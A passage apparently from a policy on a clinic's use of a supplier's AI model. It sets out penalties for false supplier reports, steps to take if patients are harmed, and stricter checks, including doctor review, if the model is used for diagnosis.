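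A knowingly false report ends the contract and triggers the agreed penalty. If the deception may have harmed patients, the supplier should also tell the health regulator. Harm to a patient is an emergency whatever the reports show. The clinic should immediately stop using the model and inform the supplier, as the AI Act will require of deployers of high-risk systems.

The policy should lapse if the clinic wants to use the model for diagnosis. The model would need new tests and probably approval as a medical device, and a wrong answer could injure someone hours before the next daily hash. The supplier should then require hardware-backed evidence for each answer, and a doctor should check every diagnosis before acting on it.
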